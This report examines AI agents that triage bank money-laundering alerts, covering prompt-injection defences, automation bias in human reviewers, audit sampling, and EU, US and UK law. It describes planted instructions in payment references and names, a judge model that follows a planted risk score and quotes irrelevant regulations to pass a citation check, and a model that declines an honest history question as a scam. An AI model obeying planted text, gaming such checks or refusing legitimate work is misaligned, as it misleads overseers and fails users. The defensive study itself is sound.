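As a compromise, a separate model could read each payment reference and choose a label from a fixed list, such as rent, salary, invoice or unclear. The investigation agent would receive only the label. A planted instruction could still cause the wrong label, but it could not reach the investigation agent, which has access to tools. The bank would lose any detail that the list doesn't cover.

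Unit21 uses fixed program code to query databases and give its agent a prepared summary. The agent does not write queries or choose how to search, so a strange name is treated as data, not as an instruction. Perelman says this design is why no prompt injection has worked.

The search flaw shows that fixed code is not enough by itself, because the code that built the search copied the altered name without cleaning it. The code has to handle every character that the receiving program treats as a command. Real names contain punctuation too, so deleting it could make the search miss the right person. The software should also check that the results concern the customer, for example by comparing dates of birth. If they don't, it should report a failed search rather than a clean record.

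Limits on tools worked better than filters in Ma and colleagues' tests. Progent restricts the agent to the tools that the user's request calls for. ROPE accepts a sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment, only if it can trace that detail back to the user. With Progent, ROPE or DRIFT, no more than 11% of attacks succeeded on any type of request. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by at most 7 percentage points with Progent or ROPE, but with DRIFT it fell by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

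Such limits on tools suit an investigation agent, which has to look things up but rarely needs to move money. However, the agent must be able to recommend closing an alert, and it must base that recommendation partly on text from outside the bank. An instruction planted in that text could change the recommendation without the agent calling a forbidden tool.

Wang and colleagues identify a similar problem in research on defences generally. Many defences do well in tests because they stop outside information from influencing the agent, and most of the tests use tasks that don't require such information. When Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks that do require it, none protected the agent reliably while also letting it do useful work and respond quickly. Running an agent with some of the defences that control its actions cost up to three times as much as running it unprotected.

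A bank could let the agent treat text from a customer or a stranger as a reason for suspicion, but allow it to recommend closing an alert only on evidence from the bank's own records or another independent source. A planted instruction to close the case would then have no effect. However, honest customers whose only evidence is their own explanation would have their alerts stay open until a person looked at them. Nobody seems to have measured how many such customers there would be.

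Limits on output can help even after an attack has misled the model. Positive Security's bank now converts any code in the assistant's answers into harmless text, which protects the customer's session however the code got there. Blue41 recommends that assistants not freely create links or ask for passwords, and that banks watch for unusual behaviour. Blue41 sells software for such monitoring, but its other recommendations don't require it.

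None of these measures can establish whether a customer's explanation is true. Torres and colleagues' evidence checks can confirm that a model quoted an invoice correctly, but a forged invoice would pass them. If a customer says that €40,000 came from selling a boat, the bank has to look for a buyer, a registration or an earlier payment for the boat, and it should not rely on the customer alone for any of them.

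## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Asking for proof that a customer sold a boat is usually an investigator's job. Whether anyone asks depends on which cases the bank sends to investigators, how long they have for each one, and how much they trust what the agent has already written.

### Who sees which cases

A bank that uses an agent can involve human reviewers at three points. They can confirm every decision, as with the FIS agent. They can see only the cases the agent escalates, while the agent closes the rest by itself. Or they can review a sample of the closed cases.

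| What people do | Errors they can find | Errors they cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm every decision | Wrong closures and wrong escalations | Few in principle, but they may approve a mistake without checking |
| See only escalated cases | Wrong escalations | Every wrong closure |
| Audit a sample of closures | Wrong closures in the sample, which also give an estimate for the rest | Individual wrong closures outside the sample |

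If people review only the cases the agent escalates, they can catch its false alarms but not the launderers it has cleared. Their corrections would all concern harmless cases it should not have escalated, so an agent that learned from them would gradually escalate less. An agent that abstains when it is unsure sends people more of the doubtful cases, but they still don't see the cases it wrongly closes with confidence.

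Apart from any legal duty to review, the choice is largely about staff. Suppose a bank gets 255 alerts a day, each takes 20 minutes, and an analyst has six productive hours a day:

analysts = (255 × 20) / (6 × 60) = 14.2

About 14 analysts could keep up with all 255 alerts at 20 minutes each, with no allowance for holidays. If the agent closed 80% of the alerts and people reviewed only the other 51, three analysts would be enough. The bank could save even more, and still have a person confirm every decision, if analysts spent two minutes on the agent's summary instead of 20 minutes on the case. One or two analysts could then approve all 255 decisions, but two minutes is hardly long enough to open the account history, so they wouldn't really be checking the agent's work.

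Consultants claim smaller savings. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* estimates that AI tools that assist investigators raise productivity by 15 to 20%. The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%* reports McKinsey's claim that it has seen banks cut human processing time by more than 40% with agents that run a whole investigation. That would reduce 14 analysts to eight or nine. McKinsey also says 30 to 50% of the agents in such a system may have to work on quality checks and traceability.

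These are McKinsey's own figures, and it advises banks on this kind of project. It also says that agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when measured against a checklist. But a report can cover every item on a checklist and still reach the wrong conclusion, and none of these figures measures how much laundering was missed.

### How a risk score affects fraud analysts

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research on how automation bias leads people to follow a system's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. An analyst who has to confirm an agent's decision could make either mistake.

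Two experiments tested how the same three professional fraud analysts worked with and without a model's help. Both used real payments that an online shop's fraud model could not confidently classify. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then also the model's risk score, and finally an explanation listing the six details that had influenced the score most.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used a sample in which half the payments were fraudulent. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) kept the actual fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as they would at work.

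| Fraud rate | What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments rejected | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Data only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 |
| 50% | Data and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 |
| 50% | Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 10–13% | 43–50 |
| 15% | Data only | 77% | 49% | 19% | 79 |
| 15% | Data and score | 82% | 49% | 12% | 51 |
| 15% | Data, score and explanation | 81–83% | 38–41% | 8–12% | 58–67 |

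The analysts missed at least half the fraud in every condition, including when they worked from the data alone. A bank therefore can't assume that a person will correct the model's mistakes on doubtful cases. These were the hardest payments, so the miss rate can't be generalized to all fraud.

The score had different effects in the two experiments. In the earlier one, analysts' accuracy fell to about chance with the score, although the evidence for a real drop is weak (p = 0.08). In the later one, accuracy rose and the share of payments passed to a senior colleague fell from 5.9% to 2.2%. The later experiment is more convincing because it used the real fraud rate and 500 payments per condition, compared with 200 for the matching conditions of the earlier one. Half the payments in the earlier experiment were fraudulent, and analysts who expect about one in seven may reject too few at that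 rate.

Even in the later experiment, the score did not help the analysts catch more fraud. They rejected fewer honest payments, but the shop's estimated losses hardly changed because missed fraud costs more than a rejected honest payment. They decided almost 30 seconds faster with the score, though some of that could be due to practice, since they always worked without it first.

The explanations made the analysts slower and did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions. When Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced the explanations with randomly chosen details, the analysts performed about as well. But the analysts felt better informed with the genuine explanations, and said they were sure of 27 to 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone. A bank that only asked its analysts whether they liked the explanations would therefore be misled about whether the explanations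 improved decisions.

Explanations can also make people's decisions less accurate when the AI is wrong, as they did in an experiment described in the review *Explain To Decide* (2023). Neither fraud experiment measured how often analysts followed a wrong score, and neither used an explanation written by a language model. Fluent prose with a clear recommendation could influence analysts more than a number and six details.

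### How often people follow wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study outside finance, measured how often people followed an AI system's advice when it was wrong. The tasks were easy identification tasks. After adjusting for other differences, the study estimated that cadets at the US Military Academy followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2%.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI estimate, and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the other side of a 25% cut-off to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 were right and 38 were wrong. The paper reports the wrong changes as an automation bias rate of about 7% (38/560). But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. Time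 pressure did not make these mistakes more common, but when experts made them under time pressure, their estimates were less accurate.

Trained investigators may do better than the typical participant in studies of automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their usual work. The size of the bias also seems to depend on the interface and on whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

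An analyst's working conditions could have the opposite effect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to. Checking closures is also monotonous. Suppose the agent recommends closing 235 of the 255 daily alerts and is wrong about 1% of those 235. Each of the 14 analysts would see a wrong recommendation about once every six working days, after approving roughly 100 correct ones.

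### When analysts confirm nearly every alert

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* reports results from a working bank, where three analysts look for money mules. For a month they received alerts from a tree-based model instead of from fixed rules. The share of alerts they confirmed, called the yield, rose from 61% to 89%, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. This implies they confirmed about 269 mules a month, up from about 129.

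In this system, a tree-based model picks the accounts, so it is probably responsible for most of the higher yield. The language model receives the ten details that most affected each risk score and turns them into a short list of red flags. Analysts told the researchers that these lists took less effort than charts of the same details and helped them judge whether an alert was plausible.

The yield may also overstate the improvement. Analysts decide whether an account belongs to a mule after reading the language model's reasons why it might. The language model is instructed to give red flags that explain the score, not reasons to doubt it. If the text makes analysts more likely to confirm an alert, the yield will rise even if the alerts are no better. The researchers did not test for this. They could have withheld the score and text for a random half of the alerts and compared how many the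 analysts confirmed in each half.

The texts that language models write can contain errors. In a test on 20 confirmed mule accounts, three language models sometimes exaggerated a detail's influence on the score, occasionally tenfold, and they misread the ratio of money coming in to money going out. One published text states that "the entity" has existed for over 32 years, which is probably the customer's age. The analyst confirmed that alert, perhaps for good reasons, but the confirmation does not show whether the analyst noticed the mistake.

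Analysts can also miss most laundering even when most of the alerts they review are correct, because they never see the transactions the detector doesn't flag. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, tested a detector on 1.43 million synthetic transactions and set it to raise very few alerts. It raised 72, of which 64 (89%) were correct. But about 0.1% of all the transactions were laundering, so the detector found fewer than 5% of the laundering transactions.

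### Highlighting what looks suspicious

A system can direct a reader to the evidence instead of arguing for a conclusion. *FraudShield* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that highlights words in a message that suggest one of four tactics: pressure to act quickly, suspicious details such as a fake web address, requests for sensitive data, and false claims of authority. In a test where 200 people read fraudulent texts, 97% of those who saw the highlights recognised the scam, compared with 76% of those who did not.

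Every text in this study was fraudulent, so the result doesn't show whether the highlights helped people tell scams from honest messages. A tool that highlighted words at random might also have made readers more suspicious. The tool can also highlight honest text. In one example, a language model received a history question that included a 1786 petition by wool workers in Leeds. The tool marked phrases such as "timely relieved" as signs of pressure, and the model treated the question as a likely scam and declined to answer. It answered normally once Xu and colleagues removed the weaker highlights.

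The participants also do not appear to have been fraud analysts. An analyst who already expects fraud might gain less from highlights, and most of the highlighted alerts would be false alarms at a bank.

### What the agent's summary leaves out

A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary cannot notice evidence that the agent never retrieved. The flaw in Unit21's name search is an example, because "no adverse news" looks the same whether the agent searched for the right person or the wrong one. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would need to see the search terms and the results.

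The summary may also mislead reviewers about why the system flagged a case. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a system for detecting illicit Bitcoin transactions. One agent gathers evidence and another finds relevant regulations. A language model acting as judge then gives a verdict with reasons, and a check cancels the verdict if the regulations don't support it. Separately, a fixed rule flags any transaction linked to a wallet with a very high risk score.

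The researchers ran 120 cases with different combinations of the judge, the check and the fixed rule switched off, and calculated how much each contributed to the flags. The fixed rule accounted for about 94%. The judge's own flags were all on legitimate transactions, and the check cancelled most of them. An analyst who read the judge's reasons would have learned almost nothing about what caused the flag.

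The judge also tended to copy the risk score in its prompt. In a separate test on 24 Bitcoin transactions with anonymised details, Chaughule and colleagues changed only the score, from 0.10 to 0.90. With the system's normal prompt, all four models they tried flagged every transaction at the high score and none at the low one. Larger models did better when the facts were readable. Llama 3.1 8B followed a deliberately wrong score 96% of the time, and the 70B version did so 16% of the time. These are older open models, and newer ones may rely less on the score.

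Accurate quotations did not help much either. When the researchers replaced the relevant regulations with ones that didn't apply, the 8B model still flagged 90% of the cases that broke the rules. It often quoted an irrelevant regulation word for word, which satisfied the system's citation check. A reviewer who only confirmed that the quotation was genuine would also have accepted it.

### Ways to make reviewers more independent

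Analysts can decide before they see the agent's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* still over-relied after making their own estimates. Deciding first saves no time, because the analyst has to do the whole investigation. A bank could do this for a random tenth of its alerts, or about 26 a day in the earlier example, which would take one or two analysts.

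Access to the original records helps if analysts have time to use it. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Links from each statement to its source, as in the FIS agent, make checking easier. But the links lead only to records the agent found, so analysts also need to run their own searches and see which of the agent's searches failed.

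In a blind second review, another analyst decides the case without knowing the earlier decision. If each analyst misses 30% of laundering cases and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If they work from the same incomplete file, they may both miss nearly the same 30%. The bank also has to settle disagreements. In Jesus and colleagues' experiment, all three analysts reviewed a small set of the same payments. Pairs of analysts agreed 77% of the time when they saw only the data and 63% when they also saw the model's score.

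Hiding the agent's score would not fully blind the judge or a human reviewer, because the evidence they receive can still hint at the score. Chaughule and colleagues tried a version of their system in which the judge could not see any scores and a person received every case where the judge and the fixed rule disagreed. But the agent that gathered the evidence had seen the scores, and they affected how it investigated. The researchers could often use features such as the number of wallet look-ups to tell whether the hidden score had been high or low.

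This version sent all eight illicit transactions in the test to a human reviewer, whereas the original system had sent 35 to 45%. But the share of legitimate transactions sent to a reviewer also rose, from 57% to 73% with one language model and from 50% to 100% with another.

A cheaper measure is to tell reviewers where the system tends to fail. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people on three tasks, including spotting fake reviews. The descriptions could make people more accurate, partly by helping them notice the AI's mistakes and partly by encouraging them to rely on it where it was stronger. A bank could, for instance, warn analysts that its agent often misreads ratios, but someone would have to discover the problem first. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports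 that attempts to reduce automation bias have had limited or mixed success.

### Giving cases to the right reviewer

When staff are scarce, the number of frauds caught also depends on who gets which case. Suppose one analyst catches 95% of easy frauds and 80% of hard ones, while a colleague catches 90% and 50%. There are 100 frauds of each kind, and each analyst has time for 100 cases. Together they catch 145 frauds if the better analyst takes the easy ones, and 170 if the better analyst takes the hard ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point and criticises methods that would send every case to the best analyst.

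*FiFAR* (2023), a fraud research dataset, includes a simple baseline for assigning cases to reviewers. Software declines the 5% of cases with the highest risk scores and sends the next highest to randomly chosen reviewers until they have no time left. It accepts everything else, so a fraud can go through because no reviewer had time to check it. More advanced versions estimate how well each reviewer handles different kinds of case and choose the assignments with the lowest expected loss for the whole batch. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) also accounts for the different costs of missing a fraud and wrongly blocking a payment.

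To use these methods, a bank has to know how often each reviewer is wrong. This is difficult because the bank rarely learns whether a declined payment was fraudulent or a closed alert involved money laundering. It would have to estimate error rates from cases that several people had examined independently, and those people could all make the same mistakes.

### How many closures to audit

A random audit is the only one of the three arrangements that can estimate how many bad cases an agent closes without a person checking every closure. If the agent wrongly closes a share p of cases, the chance that a random sample of n closures contains no mistakes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence after a clean audit:

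p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Closures audited, with no misses found | Highest plausible miss rate | Misses this allows per 100,000 closures | Work at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 17 analyst-days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 167 analyst-days |

A bank can find no errors in an audit of 300 cases and still have a serious problem. If it correctly escalated 4,000 laundering cases over the same period but missed 1,000, it would have missed a fifth of all the laundering cases among its alerts.

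The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every mistake they see. If they recognise only half, a clean audit of 300 closures is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 2%. The analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment caught about half the fraud in difficult payments, but they spent about a minute on each payment, and an auditor would have longer. Auditors should run their own searches, because an auditor who only rereads the agent's file will miss whatever the agent failed to find.

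A bank will probably find more mistakes per hour if it audits suspicious-looking closures, such as those with a failed search or with only the customer's word as evidence. But such an audit can't measure the miss rate for all closures, and a launderer who worked out what triggers an audit could avoid one. The bank also needs to audit a random sample. It can spread this sample out, for example by auditing 25 closures a week for 12 weeks, as long as it restarts the count whenever it changes the model or the model's instructions.

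## What the law requires of automated decisions and human review

The law also limits how much a bank can rely on an agent to handle alerts. Suppose a customer receives small transfers from 30 strangers in a week and sends the total abroad the next day. The bank's software raises an alert, an agent closes it as ordinary family support, and nobody at the bank reviews the alert. A year later, the police find that the customer was laundering money for a gang of scammers, and that the bank should have filed a suspicious activity report.

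The table gives the likely answers as of December 2026. The EU column describes rules that apply from July 2027.

| Question | EU | United States | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is answerable? | The bank | The bank | The bank, and possibly individual staff |
| Must the bank have a record of why the agent closed the alert? | Yes | No general duty | The regulator expects adequate reasons |
| Did a person have to decide? | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not expressly |

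### Who is answerable for the missing report

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards on money laundering. It recommends that countries require banks to report suspicions and forbid them to tell the customer. The EU, the US and the UK have written both rules into law. These laws apply whether a person or a program examines the transactions, and a bank can't transfer its reporting duty to a software vendor.

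*Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, entered into force on 9 July 2024 but applies only from 10 July 2027. Until then, banks follow national laws based on an older directive, which also covers reporting and confidentiality.

Under the new European Union regulation, a bank must promptly report funds or activities if it "knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect" a link to crime. This applies to any amount and to attempted transactions. The words "reasonable grounds" matter most when an agent closes an alert, because the bank could have broken the law even if no employee suspected anything. It has to assess transactions against every relevant fact in its possession, and the 30 transfers were in its own records.

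American banks must likewise report transactions they have reason to suspect. In the UK, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 uses a similar test, but it also makes it a crime for individuals working in regulated firms to fail to report. That offence would be hard to apply to an alert nobody read, because it depends on what information reached a particular person. The FCA could more easily act against the bank for weak controls, as it did with Starling.

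### The penalty against Starling

The FCA fined Starling nearly £29 million, which would have been almost £41 million if the bank had not settled early (*Final Notice*, 2024). The failures involved much simpler software than the bank's current agent, but an agent could fail in similar ways.

Starling opened 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing in September 2021 not to. In one case, a control did not update correctly, and 294 customers whom Starling had removed over concerns about financial crime were able to open new accounts. Suspicious activity reports already existed on 161 of those customers.

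Starling's sanctions screening had a less visible fault. From July 2017, a configuration error meant that the software compared individual customers with only 39 of the 3,088 names on the UK sanctions list. The system produced no sanctions alerts about individual customers between July 2022 and the end of January 2023, when a review found the problem. After fixing the error, Starling screened its 3.5 million customers again and got about 48,000 alerts. Figures on the number of alerts might have exposed the problem much earlier, but Starling had kept none. An agent that wrongly closes alerts would be just as hard to notice, because reviewers would see few alerts whether there was little crime or the system was missing it.

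Consultants found that Starling's senior managers disagreed about who was responsible for the restriction on new accounts. The engineers who had to change the bank's systems did not know about the restriction.

The FCA fined Starling for breaching the restriction and for failing to take reasonable care to maintain adequate risk-management systems. It did not base the fine on any particular laundered payment, so a bank could face the same finding over an agent even if nobody could prove that a specific closure was wrong. The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan to write separate rules for AI, so these general duties matter most for agents.

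### Whether a person had to decide

Article 76 of the new European Union regulation allows banks to make automated decisions, including with AI, on three conditions:

1. The system may use only data that the bank obtained through customer due diligence, meaning its checks on who its customers are and how they use their accounts.
2. A person must intervene meaningfully in certain decisions: whether to start, refuse or keep a relationship with a customer, whether to carry out an occasional transaction, and whether to increase or reduce the checks on a customer.
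3. The customer can get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

The second condition does not list closing an alert as a decision, and in the example the customer relationship simply continued, so the more natural reading is that no person had to approve closing the alert. A lawyer could argue that the bank decided to keep the customer when it closed the alert. That argument would be stronger if the agent had been choosing between closing the alert and closing the account. If the agent had also moved the customer into a category with fewer checks, a person would have had to intervene in that decision.

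These conditions protect customers from unfair treatment much more than they protect the public from missed laundering. When an alert is wrongly closed, the launderer benefits and is unlikely to challenge the decision.

The first condition could restrict what an agent reads. A bank may check a customer's background as part of due diligence, but it is less clear whether an open-ended web search by an agent always qualifies. The regulation also bars banks from using personal data processed under it for commercial purposes, so a bank could not reuse an agent's case files to sell loans.

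The second condition does not clearly cover blocking a payment from an existing customer's account, because an occasional transaction is one outside an ongoing relationship. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, may cover it. Article 22 restricts decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Stopping a €20 purchase probably doesn't have such an effect, but freezing someone's only bank account probably does. Subject to safeguards, a bank may still automate a significant decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the customer explicitly agrees.

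A bank cannot avoid Article 22 simply by having someone approve whatever the system recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. Meelo (2026), a software vendor, reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million on 21 August 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts without real human intervention. Some had lost their accounts on suspicion of fraud.

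Article 76 sets no minimum time for a review, but it requires human intervention to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. A bank would struggle to show that its reviews meet this requirement if its analysts spent two minutes on each case or had no authority to overrule the agent. Given the evidence on automation bias, a supervisor has good reason to ask how often analysts disagree with the agent and what they look at before they agree.

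The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general restriction on fully automated decisions but kept safeguards, including the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the result.

The EU's AI Act adds little here. As adopted, the Act (European Union, 2024) treats scoring a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Sorting a bank's money-laundering alerts is not listed as a high-risk use, so an agent that does only this is probably outside the high-risk duties too. A bank that used the same system to decide on loans could not rely on the fraud exception for that work. The high-risk duties are also not yet in force, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) postponed the first of them to 2 December 2027.

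### American guidance that leaves out language models

American regulators replaced their main guidance on banks' models on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), withdraws the 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because it considers them "novel and rapidly evolving".

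The guidance on model risk could therefore cover only part of a typical screening system. It covers a tree-based model that gives each payment a risk score. It does not cover hand-written rules, because it leaves out software with no statistical theory behind it. It also does not cover the language model that investigates the resulting alerts, whose task requires the most judgement.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) contains the same exclusion but adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the right controls for tools the guidance does not cover. It also warns that regulators may act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. Banks are legally required to report suspicious activity, so the exclusion would be no defence for a bank whose agent closed alerts it should have escalated.

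The guidance is also voluntary for the models it does cover. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Still, much of its advice would suit an agent. For example, it recommends that banks have models challenged by independent experts with enough influence to force changes, and that they check a vendor's product even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

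A second change could affect how regulators treat a missed report. *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), proposes new rules for the programmes that banks must run against money laundering. The proposal separates whether a bank has designed an adequate programme from whether it carries out that programme "in all material respects".

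Under this test, one wrong closure would probably not make the programme ineffective. National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) reports that FinCEN acknowledges no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. But an agent can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) lists examples of material failures, including risk assessments that leave higher risks inadequately covered and controls that a bank consistently fails to carry out for lack of resources. If the agent in the example routinely treated transfers from strangers as family support, the bank could have the first kind of failure.

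The proposal also gives banks a reason to adopt AI. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026), effective use of AI or other advanced monitoring tools could count in a bank's favour. To get this credit, a bank would need evidence that its agent works, and closing a large number of alerts does not show that.

None of this is binding yet. American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) described the rule as a proposal in September 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. A final rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued it. The rule would not change the duty to file suspicious activity reports, which Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) lists among the areas left for later reform.

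### What record must exist

The new European Union regulation requires banks to record each assessment of potentially suspicious activity, whether or not it leads to a report. The record must include the information the bank considered and the result. The bank must keep it for five years after the relationship with the customer ends.

If the agent's file in the example contained only the words "closed, family support", the bank would have a result but no record of what the agent considered. A better record would contain the transfers, the customer's file, the agent's searches and what they returned. It should also identify the model version and its instructions, although the regulation does not mention these. The bank cannot rely on rerunning the agent later, because the same model can look up different things and reach a different decision.

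The European Union regulation also makes a compliance officer responsible for sending reports to the authorities, but it does not require the officer to see the alerts that an agent has closed. A bank could give the officer a regular sample of these closed alerts, which would make it harder for the officer to remain unaware of a problem.

In the United States, by contrast, FinCEN and the banking regulators said in October 2025 that banks have no general duty to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. A bank that kept no such records would save work, but it would find it hard to defend an agent's decision to close an alert or to find other alerts closed through the same mistake.

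In 2021, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed six online challenger banks and criticised inconsistent or inadequate reasons for dismissing alerts. A language-model agent could easily make the reasons consistent by writing every closure in the same format, but whether they are adequate depends on the evidence behind them.

### Tipping off and the customer's right to reasons

A bank that suspects money laundering must not warn the customer, who could move the money or destroy evidence. The new European Union regulation's ban on tipping off prevents a bank from telling the customer that it has sent a report or will send one, or even that it is assessing or has assessed the customer's transactions for suspicious activity. Read literally, the ban also prevents a bank from telling an honest customer that it looked into a payment and found nothing wrong.

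The conflict is sharpest when the bank has stopped a payment. Suppose a florist tries to send €12,000 to a supplier, and the bank suspects that the money comes from crime. Under the regulation, the bank must hold the payment until it has filed a report and followed any instructions from the authorities. If they do not tell it otherwise within three working days, it may release the payment after assessing the risk. The florist may lose the order because of the delay, and the bank cannot tell her why it held the payment.

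Delaying a suspicious payment can warn the people behind it. The regulation therefore lets a bank carry out the payment if holding it would probably frustrate efforts to pursue them, as long as the bank informs the authorities immediately afterwards. An agent that automatically blocked every payment with a high risk score could not make this choice sensibly, because the right answer may depend on an investigation about which the agent has no information.

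The right to an explanation does not remove the conflict, because Article 76 makes an exception for reports. Decisions with more than one reason are the difficult cases. If the bank closes the florist's account because she did not supply required documents, it can tell her so, and she can challenge the decision. If it also reported her, it must not tell her that. If the report was the only reason, the bank may be able to say almost nothing safely. It should not invent another reason, since she would waste time answering a concern the bank does not have.

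A bank can also reveal a report by explaining every refusal except those that involve one, because launderers will soon learn what a missing explanation means. The bank could avoid this by sending everyone the same short message, which also makes probing harder, but many honest customers would then get less information than the law allows. It can be more open when it has stopped a payment to protect the customer from a thief or scammer, but it still must not disclose any report on the recipient.

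An appeal can help even when the customer does not know the full reason for the decision. The bank could let the florist submit invoices and ask an employee who was not involved in the decision to review them alongside the complete file. The florist would learn the outcome but not what prompted the check. This is weaker than an ordinary appeal, because she cannot explain that 30 deposits from strangers were payments for wedding flowers if she doesn't know the deposits are the problem. The bank can reduce this disadvantage by asking general questions about her business and its income, as it may do in ordinary due diligence. Supervisors can also check how the bank handles such appeals, because the European Union regulation allows the bank to disclose the details to them.

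Customer-service assistants add another way to break the ban. If an assistant has access to alerts or draft reports, a customer might get it to reveal them through persistent questioning or prompt injection. The bank should therefore keep them out of any data the assistant can reach.

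## Testing and monitoring a system in use

A bank that wants American regulators to give it credit for using AI would have to show that its agent works, and keep checking that it does, because the model, the customers and the offenders all change. The bank would find few examples to follow in published research.

### What published studies leave out

Gabani classified 49 sources on language models in fraud detection, content moderation and related security work. None of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation tested calibration or gave a clear figure for the time or money spent per decision. One gave the running time for a batch of cases, and one gave the number of tokens used. Such reporting was a little more common in research on moderation, where four of 14 sources covered efficiency or cost.

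Gabani classified the sources alone, with no second reader to catch mistakes. The survey also searched specifically for moderation systems in live use but not for the speed and cost of fraud systems, which could explain part of the difference. Gabani closed the list in May 2026, and a check in July found newer papers that report some of the missing figures. Fraud teams may have measured all of this without publishing it, since details of a working system can help offenders.

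The survey proposes five questions that a firm should be able to answer before it relies on a language model:

1. How quickly must the whole process finish, and what share of cases will go to the language model?
2. What does each decision cost at the expected volume, and is the improvement worth it?
3. Which outputs trigger an action, which go to a person, and which lead to nothing?
4. Does the evidence support the model's reasons, and would a test detect invented ones?
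5. What does the system do under prompt injection or when someone has planted false cases in its retrieval store?

Gabani applied these questions to the FAA Framework, which investigates card fraud. Its published evaluation covers the quality of the evidence and the number of tokens used across 500 investigations, which is more than most systems report, but it doesn't cover time, cost in dollars, thresholds or attacks.

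Gabani calls the list a minimum and says firms should report the effects on reviewers and customers separately. The list has no question about change over time, so a system could pass on all five points in January and miss a new kind of fraud by June. Only one of the 18 fraud sources focused on drift.

### How a detector goes out of date

Drift can take two main forms. In covariate drift, payments change but the signs of fraud stay the same, as in December, when customers spend more and buy from unfamiliar shops. In concept drift, the signs themselves change. For example, if launderers start sending money in amounts that look like rent, a payment that looks like rent is no longer a good sign that the activity is legitimate.

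Some detectors lose much more accuracy than others on later transactions. The Random Forest in *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) had an average precision of 0.925 in validation and 0.537 on later transactions. Illicit transactions were rarer in the later period, which would lower average precision by itself. But AUROC, which does not depend on how common illicit transactions are, also fell, from 0.977 to 0.853. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) trained two models on the first 75% of the IEEE-CIS payments and tested them on the rest. AUROC fell by 0.002 for XGBoost and by 0.063 for a neural network that reads payments in sequence.

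Retraining a detector helps, but it may not stop performance from declining. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a detector that was never retrained fell from an F1 score of 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. Retrained versions did 6 to 10% better, but they also declined.

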